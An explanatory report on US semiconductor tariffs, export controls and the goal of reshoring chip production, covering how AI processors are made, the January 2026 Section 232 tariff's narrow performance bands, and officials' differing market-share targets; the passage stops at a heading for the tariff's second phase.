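# United States chip tariffs and export controls, and the aim of bringing chip production home

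## How chips are made, and the laws that tax or restrict their trade

Semiconductors, or chips, are pieces of silicon that carry tiny electronic circuits, and almost every electronic device contains some. American companies design a large part of the world's chips, but factories in Asia make most of them. The United States government wants American factories to supply a much larger share by about the end of the decade. It taxes imports of certain advanced chips, restricts exports of others (mainly to China), and, under the 2022 CHIPS Act, gives grants and a tax credit to companies that build chip factories at home. How much an import tax can help bring production home depends a good deal on how companies make chips, because an advanced chip passes through several countries before anyone uses it.

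### From design to server

Logic chips do calculations and memory chips store data. An AI processor such as Nvidia's B300, which companies buy in large numbers to train and run AI models, puts logic chips next to stacks of fast memory in a single package.

Work on an Nvidia chip begins in the United States. Nvidia, a Californian company, owns no chip factories. Its engineers design the circuits with software from firms such as Cadence and Synopsys, which are also American. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told a congressional subcommittee in April 2026 that designing a chip takes years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars. The United States has 85% of the market at this stage, according to MacroPolo's undated *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*.

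Nvidia then sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, in factories called fabs. The chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the circuit pattern onto it through a patterned plate, etch some material away, deposit some more, and repeat the process. Even a fairly simple chip takes hundreds of steps. The equipment comes from other countries. TSMC and its rivals all buy the lithography machines that project the finest patterns from ASML, a Dutch company and the only one that makes them. A finished wafer holds dozens of copies of the processor's logic chip. TSMC or a contractor tests them, cuts the wafer apart and keeps the good ones.

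AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, a stacked kind that is supplied separately. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, and most comes from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that memory grew from about half of what the four leading American designers spent on AI chip components at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

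The next step is advanced packaging, which joins finished chips closely together in one unit. TSMC does this too, mostly in Taiwan, by laying logic and memory side by side on a thin sheet of silicon wiring. In late 2024 and early 2025, a shortage of packaging capacity limited the output of AI processors more than any shortage of logic wafers did. A new American fab for logic chips would therefore bring only one step of production to the United States. The most expensive component would still come from South Korea, and a chip sent from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging would return as an import.

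After a final test, contract manufacturers mount the packaged processors on circuit boards and build the boards into servers and racks. Foxconn of Taiwan is the best known. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA GB200 Supply Chain*, a vendor's guide, also lists the American firms Supermicro and Dell. Much of the assembly for American customers takes place in Mexico and Taiwan. A trade association of technology companies has estimated that the United States imports 80% of the computing equipment in its data centres. The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026) notes that this figure is a reasonable guess rather than a customs count.

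### Why fabs are expensive, slow and mostly in Taiwan

TSMC budgeted $65 billion for its first three fabs in Arizona, according to the news site Focus Taiwan, or roughly $22 billion each. Most of the money in a modern fab goes on machines, and a single lithography machine of the most advanced type costs well over $100 million. The machines cost the same however many chips the fab makes, and the owner has to recover that cost before they become outdated, so a fab needs to run close to full. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, regularly cites high use of capacity as a reason for the company's good profit margins, and says that margins on a process become very high once the company has written off the machines.

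TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and "another one to two years to ramp it up", as quoted by the trade site SemiWiki. Wei was answering a question about a would-be competitor, Elon Musk's TeraFab project, so he had good reason to stress the difficulty. But his estimate fits TSMC's own record in Arizona, where it started work on its first fab in 2021 and began commercial production in the last quarter of 2024. By Wei's figures, a company that broke ground in January 2026, when a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips took effect, would reach full production between early 2029 and early 2031. Those dates don't include time to develop the manufacturing process. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a new generation takes five to seven years from development to volume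 output.

The industry names generations of chipmaking processes in nanometres (7, 5, 3, 2), and newer ones have smaller numbers. The numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip. TSMC counts 7 nanometres and below as advanced, and these processes brought in 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. MacroPolo puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at 90% but doesn't define "advanced", so the figure is only a rough guide.

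TSMC's lead comes partly from the foundry business. The company, which started in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government, pools orders from Nvidia, AMD, Apple and many others, so it can fill fabs that none of those customers could fill alone. The rest comes from keeping engineers close to production. TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because, as Wei explained in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a new process needs "tight integration with R&D operations". Its 2-nanometre process entered volume production in Taiwan at the end of 2025. The second Arizona fab should begin making 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, nearly five years after Taiwan did. TSMC also expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first, and by three to four later. In July 2026 it had 13 leading-edge and packaging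 fabs under way or planned in Taiwan, even as it promised another $100 billion for Arizona.

### What a tariff on chips taxes

A tariff is a tax on imports. Most American tariffs are *ad valorem*, meaning the government sets them as a percentage of the value of the goods, so a 25% tariff on a $30,000 processor comes to $7,500. The importer, usually an American company, pays it to US Customs and Border Protection when the goods enter the country. The foreign manufacturer may still bear some of the cost if it cuts its price to keep the customer, and the importer may pass some on to its own buyers. How the cost is split varies by product and has to be measured.

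Since most people buy chips inside something else, a lot turns on whether the tariff covers only the chip or also the product around it. Trade law uses the term derivative product for a good made from or containing a tariffed article, such as a server containing chips. Take a server worth $400,000, of which $300,000 is processors, and a tariff of 25%:

| What the tariff covers | Assembled in the US from imported processors | Imported fully assembled |
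| --- | --- | --- |
| Processors only, when they arrive on their own | $75,000 | nothing |
| Processors, and the full value of servers | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Processors, and only the chip content of servers | $75,000 | $75,000 |

The figures are invented, but real tariffs create the same incentives. A tariff only on processors imported on their own rewards companies for assembling servers abroad. Taxing the whole server favours assembly in the United States, while taxing its chip content does not affect where companies assemble it. None of these tariffs favours an American fab unless it can supply the processor in question, and developing that ability takes years for the most advanced processors.

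There are precedents for tariffs on goods contained in other products. Trump's 50% tariff on copper applies to the copper content of derivative products. According to *Section 232 Investigations Prompt Trade Negotiation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the January 2026 proclamation on chips covers certain logic chips and articles that contain one.

### The laws behind the tariffs

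The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, so a president who wants a tariff needs a law that delegates some of that power. These laws differ in what the government must establish before imposing a tariff.

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962*, a Congressional Research Service briefing updated in September 2026, describes the procedure. The Commerce Secretary opens an investigation, unprompted or at the request of another department or an interested party. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, carries it out in consultation with the Defense Secretary. The Commerce Secretary must report to the president within 270 days. If the Secretary finds no threat, the process ends. Otherwise, the president has 90 days to decide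 whether to agree and whether to act, and then 15 days to put any action into effect. The president may also negotiate with other countries, and can take further steps if the talks produce no agreement within 180 days.

BIS began its chip investigation on 1 April 2025, and the Commerce Secretary reported on 22 December, five days before the deadline. President Trump signed the proclamation on 14 January 2026, and the tariff took effect the next day.

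Congress never defined "national security" in Section 232, but the factors it told officials to weigh include the economic welfare of domestic industries as well as the needs of defence, and this breadth makes the law powerful. Presidents used it sparingly for decades. The Congressional Research Service counts 24 investigations or related actions from 1962 to 1995. Eight found a threat, and seven of those concerned petroleum. Trump's second administration had opened 13 investigations by September 2026, and all nine that it had concluded found a threat. In *Section 232 Explained*, a July 2026 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, trade specialist William Reinsch considered these tariffs the hardest to defeat in court because judges are reluctant to second-guess a president on national security. He also noted that the government faces no penalty for missing the law's deadlines.

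Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, act against foreign government practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. USTR must give notice, take comments, hold a hearing if anyone asks for one, and review any resulting tariff every four years. These cases target particular countries, so the duty depends on where the goods come from, whereas a Section 232 tariff can apply to a product from anywhere. The main example is China, and USTR has taxed a wide range of Chinese goods, including chips, since 2018. The rates stood between 7.5% and 100% in August 2026, according to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026).

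The president can no longer impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring a national emergency. Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on nearly every country, but on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA authorises no tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax, and that Congress has always been explicit when it delegates the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six also relied on the principle that a president needs clear authorisation for such consequential decisions, while the other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

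The decision left the chip tariff standing. The justices contrasted IEEPA with Section 232, which expressly refers to duties, and so if anything strengthened the legal basis for Section 232 tariffs. For other goods, Trump replaced the IEEPA tariffs with a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the 1974 act. Tariffs under that section are limited to 15% and 150 days, according to Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026). When the tariff expired in July 2026, USTR replaced it with Section 301 duties of 10% or 12.5% on 60 economies because, it said, they fail to keep out goods made with forced labour. Semiconductors are exempt from those duties, according to *US June Durable Goods Orders Edge Up 0.3%, Missing Expectations*, by the market-research firm TrendForce. In late November USTR (2026) made findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity and proposed further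 action. The resulting duties could start in January 2027, according to Almazora's *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (2026).

### Export controls

An export control is a rule requiring a licence to send certain goods or technology to certain places or buyers. BIS, the same bureau that investigates imports under Section 232, writes these rules, decides on licence applications and enforces its decisions. An importer can always pay a tariff and take the goods, but a sale that needs an export licence is illegal if BIS refuses one.

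BIS can also require a licence for goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or equipment. For example, a new round of American controls almost entirely closed the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory to Samsung, a South Korean company. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung had shipped about $1.4 billion worth of it to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before the controls took hold. The government could not have used a tax to restrict exports from the United States, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

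Tariffs apply to imports and export controls to exports, and the official reasons for them also differ. In the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), Trump justified the January tariff partly as a way of "incentivizing the development of domestic manufacturing of certain semiconductors". This is an argument for reshoring, which means bringing production back to a country or adding it there in place of imports. The legal grounds for export controls are national security and foreign policy, chiefly keeping advanced technology from foreign militaries. Controls can also influence where companies build, because they change who may buy the chips, but officials do not justify them on that basis.

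## The goal: what share of which chips, and by when

No American law sets the share of chips that the country should make. In the proclamation that imposed the chip tariff, Trump wrote that domestic supply chains should be able to meet "current and future domestic demand", but he gave no percentage target or deadline. Officials have given percentages in speeches and interviews, measured against four different totals: the world's capacity to make chips of all kinds, the world's output of leading-edge chips, the chips Americans use, and the chips Taiwan makes. A target of "40%" can mean a modest expansion or dozens of new fabs, depending on the total.

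### What officials have said

The Biden administration's target was for leading-edge logic chips. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, announced on 26 February 2024 that, with money from the CHIPS Act, American fabs were on track to supply about 20% of all such chips by the end of the decade, starting from zero. A year earlier she had promised only two or more large clusters of leading-edge fabs, and she moved to a percentage after seeing what companies were applying to build. Her department gave priority to projects that would be running by 2030 and turned down worthy ones that would open later, according to the transcript, CSIS's *Secretary Raimondo* (2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *One Year Later*, a blog post from the week after the announcement, also gives the 20% figure, with 2030 as the year.

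Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, doubled the figure and brought the date forward, but he has changed what it measures from one appearance to the next. In an interview with NewsNation in late September 2025, he described a proposal he had put to Taiwan: "We're producing half, and you're producing half." The Taipei Times reported that he also said the United States had been making "2 percent of the chips we need" when he arrived, and that he aimed to reach 40% by the time he left, which he then raised to 50%. *Why the U.S. wants to move half its chip production needs stateside* (Nusca, 2025) quotes him in the same interview on making perhaps half of the chips "we need for American consumption". He therefore treated a split with Taiwan and a share of American use as more or less the same thing.

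In December 2025 the goal was 40% to 50% of American chip consumption, according to the Taipei Times. In January 2026, after the United States and Taiwan agreed a trade deal, it was 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain and production, with a 100% tariff as the alternative, DW reported. Lutnick (2026) gave the most precise version on 3 February in *Keynote Address by Howard Lutnick, U.S. Secretary of Commerce*, which set a goal of "40 percent market share in leading-edge semiconductor manufacturing" by the end of the administration, up from zero. But on 2 September he again described the goal in terms of Taiwan's output, telling CNBC that "Taiwan will bring 40% of their chip production to America," as Chen and Chi reported in *Lutnick*.

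Lutnick gave the latest version of the goal on 4 December 2026, at the groundbreaking for TSMC's newest Arizona plant. According to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026), he said that American factories were making less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans used when Trump took office, and that the share was heading to 40% and then 50%. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026) reported the same starting point and the 50% but omitted "cutting-edge", which turns a claim about the newest chips into one about all chips. Neither report gives a date for reaching 50%.

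Trump's forecasts are larger still, and they refer to the whole world. On 15 May 2026 he told Fox News that he expected "40 to 50 percent of the world chip business" by the end of his term, and that it should be even more, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the interview. In June he promised nearly 50% of the chip market "very soon", according to The Standard's *US will have nearly 50 percent of chip market very soon*. In July he expected "40 to 50 to 60% of the chips" at about the time he leaves office in January 2029, according to Chen, Lien and colleagues' *Trump Predicts US Will Return to Dominate Global Chip Production*. Experts have called even 50% impossible by then, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026).

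### Four totals and several starting points

The onshore share is the part of some total that American factories make. These are the totals that officials have used:

| Total | American share at the start | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World capacity, all chips | about 10% in 2022 | Trump: 40% to 60% by January 2029 |
| World output of leading-edge chips | zero in early 2024 | Raimondo: 20% by 2030. Lutnick: 40% by January 2029 |
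| Chips used in the United States | about 10% of all chips; under 2% of leading-edge chips | Lutnick: 40%, then 50% |
| Taiwan's production | does not apply | Lutnick: 40% of it to move, or a 50-50 split |

The proclamation's "approximately 10 percent" and Lutnick's "less than 2 percent" are both shares of the chips Americans use, and both can be true because they cover different chips. The 10% covers every chip the country requires, including the mature-node chips in cars and machines, some of which older American fabs supply. The 2% covers only leading-edge chips. As an invented example, suppose Americans use 1,000 wafers' worth of chips in a month, 200 of them leading-edge. If American fabs supply 4 of those 200 and 96 of the other 800, they supply 2% of the leading-edge chips and 10% of the total. Lutnick's remark of September 2025 that the country made 2% of all "the chips we need",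 taken literally, contradicts the proclamation.

The leading-edge figure also depends on the month. Raimondo's zero was for February 2024, and TSMC's first Arizona fab began commercial production late that year, shortly before Trump took office. The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* estimates that the fab's output, up to 24,000 wafers a month, is 2.3% of the advanced wafers the world will make in 2026. This estimate makes Lutnick's "less than 2 percent" for January 2025 believable, although his figure is a share of American use rather than world output.

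Trump said in the proclamation that the United States "fully manufactures" about 10% of the chips it requires, while it consumes roughly a quarter of the world's. American fabs held about a tenth of world capacity in 2022, so their entire output would have covered something like 40% of American consumption (10 divided by 25). Some of the gap between 40% and 10% presumably comes from exports, and some from the word "fully", which Trump didn't define, since a chip that leaves an American fab for packaging in Asia is only partly made at home. The 40% is a rough estimate because the quarter is probably a share of sales and the tenth is a share of wafers, and a wafer of AI processors sells for far more than a wafer of car chips.

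The starting share also depends on other choices about what to count. TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023) puts the American share of foundry capacity at 6% in 2023, against 46% for Taiwan. That figure leaves out the fabs where Intel makes its own processors and Micron makes memory. In the same release, TrendForce counts 16 and 14 nanometres and newer as advanced, while TSMC counts only 7 nanometres and newer. Raimondo and Lutnick set no such cut-off for their targets, so an official could later declare success or failure by choosing one.

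Lutnick's goal of supplying 50% of American use may be smaller than his goal of 40% of the world market. If Americans use a quarter of the world's leading-edge chips, as they do of chips in general, then half of their use is an eighth of world output, which is less than Raimondo's 20%. Lutnick's two goals would require the same production only if Americans used 80% of all leading-edge chips. AI data centres probably push the American share above a quarter, but 80% would be very high.

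### How many wafers each target would take

Wafer capacity, the number of wafers that fabs can process in a month, allows a rough comparison. Asked about the 50-50 proposal in 2025, Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Taiwan's Central News Agency that Taiwan makes 5.7 million wafers a month and that the United States made 1.12 million in 2022. The Taipei Times, which published these figures, also reported his estimate that the American total was 10% of world capacity, which implies a world total of 11.2 million wafers a month.

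A new American fab adds to the world total as well as to the American part of it, so doubling capacity doesn't double the share. If R is everyone else's capacity and s is the desired share, the United States needs a capacity of R × s / (1 − s). For a 20% share it needs a quarter of what everyone else has, for 40% two-thirds, and for 50% as much as everyone else put together. Subtracting the 1.12 million it already had gives the new capacity required, in millions of wafers a month:

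| Target | If nothing else changes | If everything else grows by half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of world capacity | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 40% of world capacity | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| 50% of world capacity | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| 60% of world capacity | 14.0 | 21.6 |
| Equal with Taiwan, through new American fabs | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Equal with Taiwan, by moving Taiwanese capacity | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Half of American use, counting all American output | 0.3 | 1.0 |
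| Half of American use, counting only chips fully made at home | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The last two rows assume that American use is a quarter of the world total, or 2.8 million wafers a month, and that American buyers take the output. Part of the 1.1 million in the bottom row could come from packaging American wafers at home, without any new fabs.

In the right-hand column, other countries' capacity and American demand grow by half between 2022 and the end of 2028, or 7% a year. That is a reasonable guess, because SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook*, from the trade association of chip-equipment makers, projects that world capacity on 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size in common use, will grow by 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. At 7% a year, the United States would have to add 0.56 million wafers a month to keep its 10% share of world capacity. An American capacity of 10.08 million wafers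 a month would be half of the world total if other countries' capacity did not grow, but only 40% with this growth.

The American share of world chip capacity depends heavily on how much other countries build. *New Report Projects Positive Impact of CHIPS Act, but Challenges Remain*, from the Semiconductor Industry Association, projects that American capacity will triple by 2032 while the American share rises only from 10% to 14%. Tripling 1.12 million wafers a month gives about 3.4 million. Ezell used the same 3.4 million for the end of this decade and thought it might be as much as 20% of the world total. Both shares can't be right for the same year, because 3.4 million is 20% of a world total of 17 million wafers a month and 14% of a total of 24 million.

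The two rows on Taiwan may explain why Lutnick switches so easily between "40%" and "50-50". Moving 40% of Taiwan's 5.7 million wafers a month to the United States, or 2.3 million, would leave the two countries level at 3.4 million each. If Taiwan kept everything it has, the United States would have to build twice as much to draw level, because each wafer that moves both adds to the American total and reduces Taiwan's.

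Ezell's two figures probably count wafers of different sizes. Together they imply that Taiwan has 51% of world capacity, which seems too high given TrendForce's 46% for foundries alone, where Taiwan is unusually strong. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one, and the industry often converts everything to one size. If the American figure counts large wafers and Taiwan's counts the equivalent in small ones, the American figure becomes 2.5 million and Taiwan's share of the world falls to a more plausible 23%. Matching Taiwan would then mean adding 3.2 million small wafers a month, or 1.4 million large ones, instead of 4.6 million. The rows on world capacity don't use Taiwan's figure, so this doesn't affect them. If capacity elsewhere stays the same, a 40% share takes six times the American capacity of 2022 and a 50% share takes nine times.

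The Heritage estimate puts world output of leading-edge chips at a little over a million wafers a month. By the same formula, if nobody else expands, a 20% US share would take about 255,000 wafers a month, or 11 fabs the size of TSMC's first in Arizona, and a 40% share about 680,000, or 28 such fabs. The calculation is pessimistic in starting from that single fab, because Intel and Samsung also have advanced fabs in the United States or are building them, but optimistic in assuming that nobody else expands, because TSMC is still building in Taiwan.

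The date is the harder part of Lutnick's goal. By C.C. Wei's estimate of building times, only fabs already started when the chip tariff took effect can contribute much before Trump leaves office. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Central News Agency that Lutnick's goals "cannot be achieved during President Trump's second term", and suggested concentrating on one kind of chip first, such as 3-nanometre chips. TrendForce has forecast that the United States will have just over 20% of advanced capacity in 2030, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*, or about 28%, according to an article by the trade site SemiMedia. Either share would meet Raimondo's target, but both are well short of Lutnick's 40%, even a year after his deadline.

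### Taiwan's reply

Taiwan's government objects to the idea that its production will move. Bloomberg Government's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's trade negotiators, calling the January 2026 deal "not an industrial relocation" but an extension and expansion of Taiwan's industry. In a television interview broadcast on 8 February, five days after Lutnick's speech at CSIS, she said she had told the Americans that moving 40% was "impossible".

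Cheng argued that a fab depends on what surrounds it. By her figure, Taiwan makes almost 90% of advanced chips, because suppliers, engineers and researchers have built up around its fabs over several decades, and no government can move that network to Arizona. She compared the industry to an iceberg with an "enormous" underwater foundation, according to SpaceDaily. Taiwan would not relocate its science parks, the government-planned districts where chip companies cluster, but it was willing to share its experience of building them and help the United States develop one. Focus Taiwan's *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible'* (2026) reports her as saying that Taiwan can't "distribute" its capacity but can expand in the United States.

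The American plants are additions, and Taiwan intends to keep expanding at home too. Cheng said that capacity on the island "will only continue to grow", and that the total of its existing, unfinished and planned projects would far exceed its investment in the United States or any other country, according to Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026). Recent figures support her claim about growth. Taiwan's semiconductor output was worth about NT$4.3 trillion in 2023, and in July 2026 Raymond Greene, the senior American diplomat in Taipei, cited a projection of NT$8.4 trillion for 2026, nearly double. Some of that increase must come from higher prices for AI chips, but 40% of the projected 2026 output would still be worth more than three-quarters of Taiwan's entire output in 2023.

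Under the rule Cheng described, a Taiwanese company may take a new process abroad only after it has developed the process at home, built a fab for it there and confirmed that it can mass-produce the chips. The most advanced technology of the day must stay in Taiwan. Cheng explained that continuous research and development needs the full set of suppliers and engineers around it, which is close to the commercial reason Wei gives for starting each new process in Taiwan. Because government policy matches TSMC's own preference, it's hard to tell how much the rule restrains the company.

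The rule's effect on the American target depends on the missing cut-off for "leading-edge". If the term means only the newest process in volume production, the rule keeps TSMC's American share at zero, because Arizona will always be at least one step behind. If it means 7 nanometres and below, the 4-nanometre chips that Arizona already makes count in full, and the rule does not hinder the target. The rule applies only to Taiwanese companies, so Intel, which develops its processes in the United States, can put its newest one into an American fab as soon as it works.

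Other Taiwanese officials have repeated this position as TSMC's American plans have grown. When TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona pledge on 16 July 2026, a Cabinet spokesperson said the government would work to keep the company's most advanced technology and most of its capacity in Taiwan. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026), the economy ministry counted 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants that TSMC already ran on the island. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, had earlier answered Trump's 40-to-60% forecast by citing 16 facilities that TSMC planned for Taiwan and saying there was "no way the US can build anything close to that number".

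Kung's argument looks weaker than Cheng's. The July pledge brought TSMC's planned American sites to 12, by the US Commerce Department's count, against 13 new ones in Taiwan, so the two countries are nearly level on new construction. Taiwan leads because it already has 19 others. If all of these plants were the same size, which they aren't, and TSMC built every one, the United States would have 12 of 44, or 27%. These figures predate 4 December, when TSMC raised the pledge again, to $365 billion (Stimson 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*).

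Taiwan has been much more relaxed about a target for the share of its own chips that America makes. Asked in December 2025 about the United States making 40% to 50% of the chips it uses, President William Lai said that it depended partly on Taiwan's support and partly on whether Washington could help with land, water, electricity, workers and investment incentives. If Washington did that well, he said, the goal "becomes much more achievable". Taiwan can help with that goal without giving up any fabs, but a 50-50 split reached by moving capacity would require it to give some up. This may be why Lutnick's claim in September 2026 that Taiwan would move 40% of its production to the United States met with so little enthusiasm. Chen and Chi asked trade officials in Taipei whether they had agreed to this, but had received no answer by the time of broadcast. Kung said only that Taiwan "remains the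 main production base" and that demand for AI chips would probably raise capacity in both places.

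## The tariffs on chips and what they cover

The chip tariff that Trump imposed on 14 January 2026 applies to very few products. Proclamation 11002 puts a 25% duty on AI processors that fit one of two technical descriptions. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and few other processors fit. Trump has repeatedly threatened a much broader chip tariff, but as of 6 December 2026 he had not proclaimed one. Chips from China are subject to separate duties under Section 301.

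### The security finding and the two-phase plan

On 22 December 2025 Lutnick sent Trump a report concluding that the scale and circumstances of chip imports threaten national security. Trump accepted this conclusion and acted on it in a White House proclamation. The reasoning is that American capacity falls short of demand, so the country depends on foreign suppliers, and that a disruption in supply would hurt all 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure, as well as the armed forces, which need chips for radar, electronic warfare and missile guidance.

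The finding covers chips of every kind, the equipment for making them, and derivative products. Lutnick found more narrowly that importing AI processors at current levels threatens security when the imports do not help build up the American technology supply chain. Whether a processor counts as a threat can therefore depend on who uses it, and Trump exempted a list of uses on that basis. Outsiders have only Trump's summary of the evidence. BIS had not published the report when White & Case wrote *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), which also notes that Section 232 does not require the government to show economic injury.

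Lutnick recommended two phases. In the first, the government would negotiate with other countries and immediately tax "a very narrow category" of chips at 25%. In the second, after the talks, it would impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, along with a tariff offset programme for companies that invest in American production. Trump adopted the first phase. As for the second, he wrote that he "may consider" significant tariffs on chips, equipment and derivative products, depending on the negotiations, but he gave no rate or date.

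### Three tariff lines and two performance bands

Importers classify goods under numbered lines of the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, and the 25% duty applies to only three of these. Lines 8471.50 and 8471.80 cover processing units and certain other computer units, and 8473.30 covers computer parts and accessories. Gastelum (2026), in *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, a guide from the customs broker Joffroy, points out that the heading for integrated circuits is not included. An importer who correctly declares a chip under that heading does not owe this duty, however powerful the chip is. AI processors usually arrive on a circuit board or inside a server, which is why they fall under the three lines.

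Within those lines, the duty applies to an article that is, or contains, a logic chip in one of two bands. Each band has a range for computing power and a range for memory speed, and the chip must fall within both ranges.

The proclamation measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which the export controls also use. TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × the number of bits in each operation. MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second, and the 2 counts each step as two operations. An H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 1,980 × 8, or 15,800. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for data with many zeros, but that figure does not count toward TPP. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value applies. Memory speed is the total bandwidth between the chip and its memory, in gigabytes per second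 (GB/s).

The first band takes in chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. The second runs from 20,800 to 21,100 and from 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s. Nvidia's and AMD's published specifications, rounded here, place some well-known processors as follows:

| Processor | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside a band? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No, memory too slow |
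| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes, the first |
| Nvidia H200 NVL (plug-in card) | 13,400 | 4,800 | No, computing power too low |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 5,300 | No, memory too slow |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, the second |
| Nvidia B200 | over 35,000 | 8,000 | No, too powerful |

Gastelum stresses that both performance bands have an upper limit as well as a lower one. The tariff therefore leaves out the B200 and the newer B300, which are too powerful, although a tariff meant to reduce dependence on the most advanced foreign chips would presumably tax everything above some level of performance. White & Case infers that the bands are meant to cover processors that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, since Trump had said the government would take 25% of those sales.

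The bands also help explain why the tariff has cost American data centres so little. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or none of the duty paid, and attributes this to the exemption for data centres. The exemption does matter for the H200, but a large part of those imports probably consisted of the B200, the B300 and systems built around them, which would owe nothing even without it. If so, ending the exemption would change little unless Trump also widened the bands.

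### What an importer pays

An importer would owe $7,500 on one H200 made in Taiwan, assuming a customs value of $30,000 and no exemption. This is all from the chip tariff, since the ordinary duty on all three tariff lines is zero.

The rate applies to the value of the whole article, including any parts that are not chips. Suppose a server worth $300,000 contains eight of these processors. If it arrives fully assembled under one of the three lines, the duty is $75,000. If the processors arrive separately, the duty is 8 × $7,500, or $60,000, and the proclamation does not tax the other parts. The tariff therefore gives a modest advantage to assembling servers in the United States, for the few products it covers.

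CBP's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), the customs agency's guidance to importers, explains which other duties apply to goods covered by the chip tariff. These goods are exempt from the Section 232 tariffs on steel, aluminium, copper and vehicles, so a server's metal case adds no further charge. Trump also exempted them from the IEEPA tariffs, which no longer exist. Section 301 duties still apply, as do antidumping duties, which offset unfairly low prices. Free-trade agreements do not reduce the chip tariff. Importers pay the full 25% on a server from Mexico that contains an H200, even if it qualifies for duty-free entry under the North American trade agreement.

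Companies that import goods and later export them can normally claim drawback, a refund of up to 99% of the duty. Trump ruled this out for the chip tariff. An importer who brings in the $30,000 H200 and then sells it abroad pays the full $7,500, when drawback could have returned $7,425. The lack of drawback affects only chips that are re-exported, and it makes the tariff a real cost for them, which fits White & Case's explanation of the bands.

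The other special rule concerns foreign trade zones, sites on American soil that count as outside the country for duty purposes. Companies can store or process imports there and pay duty only when the goods leave for the American market. They can often pay the finished product's rate instead of the rate for its parts, so a company might try to avoid the tariff by building covered processors into a product it omits. Trump prevented this by requiring "privileged foreign status", which fixes a product's classification when it enters the zone.

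The duty may also not apply to processors that are tested inside a zone and then sent straight abroad. It falls due only when an importer enters goods "for consumption" in the United States, and neither the proclamation nor the customs guidance deals with this case. White & Case assumes that importing processors for testing triggers the duty, and the terms of an export licence could require that. But on the proclamation's wording alone, no duty would seem to be due on a processor that never leaves the zone for the American market.

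### The second phase

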